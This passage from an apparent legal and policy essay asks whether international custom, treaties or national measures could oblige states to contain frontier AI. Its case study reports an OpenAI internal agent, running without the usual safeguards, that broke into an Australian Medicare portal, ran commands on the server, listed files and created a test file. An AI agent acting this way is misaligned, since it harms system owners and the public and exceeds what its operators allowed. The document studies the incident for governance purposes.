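How states react to the next serious escape would be good evidence of whether the duty is real. If the injured state accused the developer's home state of breaching international law, and the home state replied that it had taken reasonable care, both would be treating the duty as real. If the home state offered only regrets and technical help, the case for the duty would be no stronger. A judgment applying due diligence to a cyberattack by private hackers would also help, because it would remove the objection that the duty concerns only the environment. Independent teams would also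 need to show that containment tests predict how systems behave outside the laboratory.

#### A cap on training compute

A cap needs a specific number, which a general duty of care cannot supply, and that number has to change over time. Finke observes that a cap would not pause AI development, because better data and methods would continue to improve models. Custom provides no committee to lower the cap in response, or to raise it when training became safer.

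Existing thresholds in European and American law are little help because they determine which developers must test and report, and none of them caps the size of a training run. Most countries have never hosted a run near any proposed cap, but they lack the chips and money to do so, so their inactivity isn't evidence of what the law requires. The states whose restraint would matter have shown no sign that they feel obliged to stop at a particular limit.

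Application is slightly more promising. Baker explains that chips are countable, traceable and easy to withhold, so the few countries that control the supply could limit Ruvia's purchases without a treaty, though they could not limit each other so easily. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and neither government is likely to stop at a cap unless it can check that the other has stopped too. Finke also describes proposals that would let each party halt the others' AI infrastructure by withholding a key. That might work very well, but it requires an unusually detailed agreement.

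A baseline could gain legal force without an agreement among states if governments showed the kind of restraint they have shown on nuclear testing. The American and Chinese governments would each have to announce the same limit on training runs, keep to it when they could afford a larger run, and say that international law required them to. Researchers could also test whether a baseline can be applied without inspectors. They could estimate the computation in a training run from power use, satellite images and chip sales, then compare the estimate with the developer's records. If such estimates were reliably close, a cap might work without inspectors, but an error of a factor of ten would make most proposed limits meaningless.

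### Norms before institutions

Those who think a baseline can be separated from agreements among states argue that the Soviet and American pauses in nuclear testing began before the monitoring network existed, and that states built the network to support a norm that was already forming. Some also think that too much attention to a treaty's formal status is harmful. An article in The Strategist urges leaders to stop repeating that the test ban treaty is not in force, because doing so could weaken compliance with the norm. Similarly, if a government keeps telling AI developers that nothing binds them until there is a treaty, they may come to believe it.

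The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) reproduces a declaration in which governments that reject the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons deny that it contributes in any way to customary law. The United States or China could issue a similar statement about an AI baseline, and it would carry great weight because both are specially affected states.

Treaty advocates reply that a norm cannot guide anyone's conduct without agreed definitions and inspection. Even the ban on nuclear tests is unclear in some cases. The United States has accused Russia of supercritical experiments, very small tests that release some nuclear energy. A strict ban covers them, but a government that declares a voluntary moratorium decides for itself what the moratorium covers. An engineer at Brask could not work out from a duty to take care whether a run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is lawful.

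Those who think a baseline can be separated from agreements among states can answer that people follow open-ended standards every day. Drivers, for example, must take reasonable care, and courts and insurers work out what that means. National regulators could do the same for AI, but if their interpretations differed, the result would not be the virtually uniform practice that customary international law requires.

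Treaty advocates have their strongest case when a state would lose by complying alone. Rietiker notes that lawyers often describe arms control treaties as interdependent, because each party's restraint depends on the others'. A compute cap fits that description closely, since a government that observed it alone would fall behind. But a government gives up nothing by refusing to help someone make a biological weapon, whatever its rivals do. Containment takes a developer some time and money, but Ruvia has its own reason to insist on it, since an escaped model could attack Ruvia's power grid as easily as anyone else's.

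## Can a baseline hold against those who refuse it?

Ruvia would be fairly easy to pressure because it hosts one frontier developer and presumably buys its chips abroad. The United States and China would be much harder to pressure. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports a UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China roughly 15 percent. All other countries share the remaining tenth, so a baseline that failed in the United States and China would miss most frontier development.

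### Why the United States rejects international control

American officials have repeatedly rejected global governance of AI in similar words. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, did so at the UN Security Council in September 2025, as Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports, and again there on 23 September 2026. Between those meetings, he told a summit in New Delhi that the administration had already said so "many times", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). President Trump went further in Shenzhen on 19 November, when he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (super intelligence, his administration's name for AI), according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

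One of Kratsios's reasons is democratic. Anews' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reports him saying that Americans' own representatives would legislate for them, and that other governments should do the same for their people. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports him saying that the United States, as the leading country, was already keeping development safe, so rapid progress was no reason to pause it or constrain it with global institutions. In New Delhi he warned against bureaucracy and centralised control, while Trump mostly talks about economic growth.

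The democratic argument is a good objection to a distant regulator, but it is weaker when an American company's system causes trouble abroad, because the people affected cannot vote in American elections. The claim that the United States already keeps development safe rests largely on voluntary arrangements, such as the June order on pre-release access to models and the September accord.

Despite its refusal, the United States is open to some cooperation. In June, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on some security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Kratsios wants governments to share best practices.

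### China's position

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council in September to support setting up a consensus-based global system for governing AI as soon as possible. CNews reports that he wanted it to include technical standards, rules that states keep improving, and emergency responses. According to dpa-AFX, he also accused "certain major Powers" of trying to keep their lead through monopoly and said AI should not become a game for rich countries. China is also building its own institution. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization.

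In his speech, Fu asked states to give development and safety equal weight and to promote open-source AI. He did not call for a slowdown, and China is meanwhile developing its own chips. A consensus-based system would also let China block any rule it disliked, as any one state could at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Russia's representative likewise asked for consensus and said each state should decide its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting.

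### What the two governments have agreed

China's foreign ministry confirmed that Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI (The Standard, *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*). The previous official talks had taken place two years earlier (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

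The firmest later commitment appears in a White House fact sheet of 25 September, published after Xi's visit to Washington. It provides for a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with its next meeting by November, and a channel for the two governments to discuss serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November the channel was not yet working, and senior officials mostly contacted each other directly, according to Reuters sources cited by the American broadcaster VOA (2026).

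Accounts of what the Shenzhen meeting in November achieved rely on what officials said afterwards. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. In the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he is quoted first applying this to "any military decisions" that AI makes and then only to "major" operations, which is a much smaller promise. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks contains either version. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays that China's state news agency reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. That describes a proposal by Xi, and it isn't limited to military uses.

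Also on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content, their timing or how they would apply. The two leaders can make written promises when they want to, as they did in Shenzhen when they and President Putin issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

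None of these commitments yet requires a developer to do anything. The incident channel is still the most useful, because a government that receives a warning cannot claim it did not know.

### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed something much broader at a summit in Barbados on 23 November. He said states should develop, within the next year, a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He suggested starting with common safety standards, a system for evaluating risks and minimum requirements for oversight, as Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale* reports. He did not assume that one model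 would suit every country, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

The request was more modest by the end of the summit, when Guterres asked states to "begin discussions" on a framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it. He didn't say the framework should be legally binding, and a non-binding one could be ready within a year even if the United States stayed away.

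A binding text looks much less likely. In July Tomas Lamanauskas, a senior official of the UN's telecommunications agency, said that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. He expected "national frameworks applied globally" instead (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Opposition also comes from outside the leading countries. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on an earlier UN digital agreement, told Goldberg that some developing countries had suspected that AI safety was a way to deny them the technology. She thinks agreement on safety is now growing.

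### Can custom form over American opposition?

Suppose a hundred states required developers to test and contain frontier models, and said that international law obliged them to impose these requirements. If the United States kept objecting, its objection might exempt it from the new rule or prevent the rule from forming at all.

To be exempt from a customary rule as a persistent objector, a state must object clearly to that rule. The American statements are early, public and frequent, but it is less clear that they object to the relevant rule. Kratsios objected to global institutions and told other governments to regulate at home, which is compatible with a duty on each state to supervise its own developers. Trump's phrase "anything to control or stifle SI" is wide enough to cover such a duty, but he announced guardrails with China one day later. The American government could reply that a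 bargain with one rival concedes nothing about customary law, and it would probably be right. To be sure of the exemption, it would have to object to the particular duty as that duty took shape.

Some scholars doubt the persistent objector rule because states have seldom relied on it successfully. The International Law Commission nevertheless kept it, so a court would probably apply it. If it did, the state with three quarters of the computing power could be exempt from a baseline that bound nearly every other state.

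The argument that the rule could not form at all relies on the North Sea judgment, which required the practice of specially affected states. For frontier AI, those are the United States and China. The ICJ's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons gives the argument some support. The court saw a growing belief that using such weapons should be illegal, but found that the nuclear powers' continuing reliance on deterrence made it harder for a customary ban to emerge.

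Critics reply that this gives powerful states a veto over everyone else. The International Law Commission warns in its commentary that "specially affected" does not refer to a state's relative power. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued in a 2018 article, *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom*, that the United States had misused the idea to claim a privileged role for itself and other powerful countries. A state can also be specially affected because it suffers the harm. Australia could claim that status because an American company's AI agent entered an Australian government server in June.

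If every possible victim counts as a specially affected state, the category includes almost every state with an internet connection and no longer singles anyone out. It seems better to look at which states can follow the particular rule. Only a few states have large training runs to limit, so a customary cap on their size could hardly form without the United States and China. Many states can prosecute an intrusion, protest about it or demand that the developer's home state prevent another. Their conduct should therefore count for more in forming a duty of containment, although that duty would still be hard to prove if the main host state kept opposing it.

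### An OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal

The breach in Australia is a good test because the facts are unusually well documented. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), whose timeline draws on almost 100 pages of official messages. All dates below are in Australian time:

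- **19 June:** After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Some reports date this to 18 June, probably because of the time difference.
- **12 August:** By this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.
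- **11 September:** Staff found the email during a daily check.
- **15 September:** The agency confirmed the weakness in its portal.
- **19 September:** The prime minister's office learned of the breach, nine days after the email.
- **24 September:** Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public.

The agent had found a way to run commands on the server through the public part of the portal, without a password. It read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. It also saw non-public aggregate statistics, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

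#### Claims against OpenAI under Australian law

Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to data protected by an access control system. It applies to someone acting abroad if the result occurs in Australia, so OpenAI's location is not a defence. The obstacle is that prosecutors must show the accused meant to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI says its models "took actions we did not intend" (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

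The Code allows a court to attribute intent to a company whose corporate culture tolerated the offence or failed to require compliance with the law. Running an AI agent without the usual safeguards would be useful evidence of such a culture. But an employee, officer or agent of the company must have carried out the prohibited act, and an AI agent is probably not an "agent" in that sense. Prosecutors would have to argue that the staff who ran the test caused the access themselves.

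A civil claim would not require proof of intent. The government could sue for negligence and seek the cost of its investigation and repairs. It would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions. OpenAI could argue that the government had left a weakness in its own portal. Even if Australia won, the damages would be small for a company of OpenAI's size.

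The late notification angered ministers most, but it is hard to base a legal claim on it. OpenAI sent its email 84 days after the breach, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), and about 30 days after discovering it. It told ITPro that it had spent the interval validating and investigating the facts. The delay was far longer than the five days in the EU's code, but Australia had no dedicated AI safety law. The government set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed a crime and whether existing law was adequate. Information Age reports that the government may introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

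#### Claims against the United States under international law

Attribution would be Australia's first obstacle. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a private company's act becomes the state's act only if the company was exercising governmental authority or acting on the state's instructions or under its control, or if the state adopted the act as its own. OpenAI was running an internal test, and nothing published suggests that the American government directed it. Australia could therefore complain only that the United States had failed to supervise the company.

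Under the Corfu Channel judgment, such a complaint would require evidence that American officials knew or should have known about the danger. OpenAI itself did not record the breach until August. The RubyGems escape had happened a month before the breach, but that alone does not show that officials knew or should have known. Australia could rely on the Pulp Mills judgment to argue that a vigilant government would have required developers to report such escapes. That argument would be stronger for a breach today, since the incidents at Hugging Face and in Australia have given the American government ample warning.

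The damage, a list of files and a small test file, also falls far short of the serious consequences that the Trail Smelter tribunal required. An intrusion into a government computer may violate a country's sovereignty even if it does little damage, but many lawyers think only a state can commit that violation, so in their view the intrusion would still have to be attributed to a state.

Due diligence is the remaining basis for a claim, and Australia and the United States would probably disagree about whether it is binding here. In a 2021 UN collection of national views on cyberspace, the United States wrote that it had not identified the state practice and *opinio juris* needed to establish a general legal duty of due diligence. Australia would also need a court that could hear the claim. Australia accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction, with some exceptions, but the United States withdrew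 its acceptance in the 1980s.

Even a successful claim might produce little more than an apology and a promise to prevent another breach. Australia could ask for that promise now, through diplomats. If the American government gave it and then did nothing, a second breach would support a much stronger claim, because Australia could prove that the government knew of the problem and point to specific steps it had failed to take.

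The reported reaction does little to support a customary duty of containment. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his ministers asked whether the company had broken Australian law. None of the reports mentions anyone accusing the United States of breaking international law.

### Lawful pressure on a refusing state or developer

Refusing to join a treaty does not breach international law, so other states are limited in how they can respond. They may always take unfriendly but lawful steps, known as retorsion, such as cancelling official visits or buying from someone else. They need a separate legal basis for any step that would break their own obligations.

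#### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is a normally illegal act that a state may take because another state has broken a duty owed to it. For example, the injured state might suspend part of a trade agreement. Under the 2001 articles, the measure must aim to make the other state comply, be proportionate to the injury, be reversible as far as possible, and not involve force. Before acting, the injured state must normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate.

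The forty treaty states therefore could not use countermeasures merely because Ruvia had stayed out. If Brask's model caused a blackout in one of them after Ruvia had ignored warnings, that state might be able to use them on the ground that Ruvia had breached its duty of due diligence. The International Law Commission deliberately left open whether uninjured states may take countermeasures, so it is unsettled whether the other thirty-nine could join in. A state that took countermeasures after misjudging the facts or the law would itself breach international law. For Australia, whose injury was small and whose legal claim is doubtful, the risk would hardly be worth taking.

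States may also take countermeasures only against other states. A government may not suspend its duties to the United States in order to punish OpenAI for something the United States did not do.

#### Sanctions

National sanctions can target a company or its managers directly. Australia first used its cyber sanctions in January 2024, when it froze the assets of a Russian man it blamed for an attack on the health insurer Medibank that exposed data on around 9.7 million customers. These sanctions cover malicious cyber activity, so they apply more readily to a thief who used Brask's model than to a developer whose test went wrong.

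Sanctions most affect people who need foreign banks or want to travel. Brask might be vulnerable if investors and suppliers abroad had to stop dealing with it. But a large American developer earns much of its money at home, and the US government could retaliate.

#### Input controls

Chip restrictions can slow a developer whether or not it has broken any rule, since states are generally free to control exports within the limits of trade law. The United States already uses them against China for strategic reasons. According to The Straits Times, Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get with a licence, and on 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

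The results so far are unclear. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips, and that it was probably "many years behind", but he is an official defending the policy. KJZZ reports that Trump told reporters that if the United States refused to sell chips, the Chinese would "make them themselves". The controls may be slowing China now while also encouraging it to become independent of the suppliers that enforce them.

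They would work much better on Ruvia. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration, promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA. A group like this could cut Brask off from new chips fairly quickly. But this group formed to protect supply chains, and its declaration does not make access to chips depend on safety testing.

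No one is well placed to use the same method against the United States. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, joined the American-led supply-chain group behind the declaration in June. Tanner and colleagues report that Taiwan, where TSMC is based, has endorsed the group's principles. Both governments would have to act against a partner they depend on.

#### Market exclusion

French President Emmanuel Macron argued in a video message to the Barbados summit that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris call, according to dpa-AFX. A government can impose such a condition through its own law, as the EU does with the AI Act, without having to find that the developer's home state has broken international law. The condition would have to be more specific than the Paris text to be enforceable.

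The table lists what each form of pressure requires in practice. The last column describes evidence that would distinguish success from a developer's promises.

| Means | What someone must detect | Proof needed | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countermeasures | A breach by the home state, such as ignoring a warning | Enough to convince other states, and a court if one has jurisdiction | The home state starts to regulate its developers |
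| Sanctions | Which company or person was responsible | Whatever the sanctioning state's law requires, usually less than a criminal trial | The target changes its conduct while similar developers without sanctions do not |
| Input controls | Where chips go, and who rents them | Sales, shipping and cloud records | Large training runs start later, or are smaller, than the developer's budget would allow |
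| Market exclusion | Which products use the model, and whether the developer meets the conditions | Test results and documents that a regulator can check | The developer adopts the safeguards everywhere, including for models it does not sell |

Detection was the main weakness in the Medicare case. The Australian government did not notice an intrusion into its own portal for almost three months, and learned of it only because OpenAI searched its records and sent an email. Heavy penalties might discourage the next developer from searching its records. A law could reduce that risk by punishing concealment more severely than the accident, and by giving outside inspectors access to records of internal tests.

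Australia could make such access a condition of doing business there. A developer that wanted Australian customers might accept, which would put its other test agents under the same supervision. If the developer left, Australian businesses would lose a supplier, and an agent running in California could still reach the Medicare portal.
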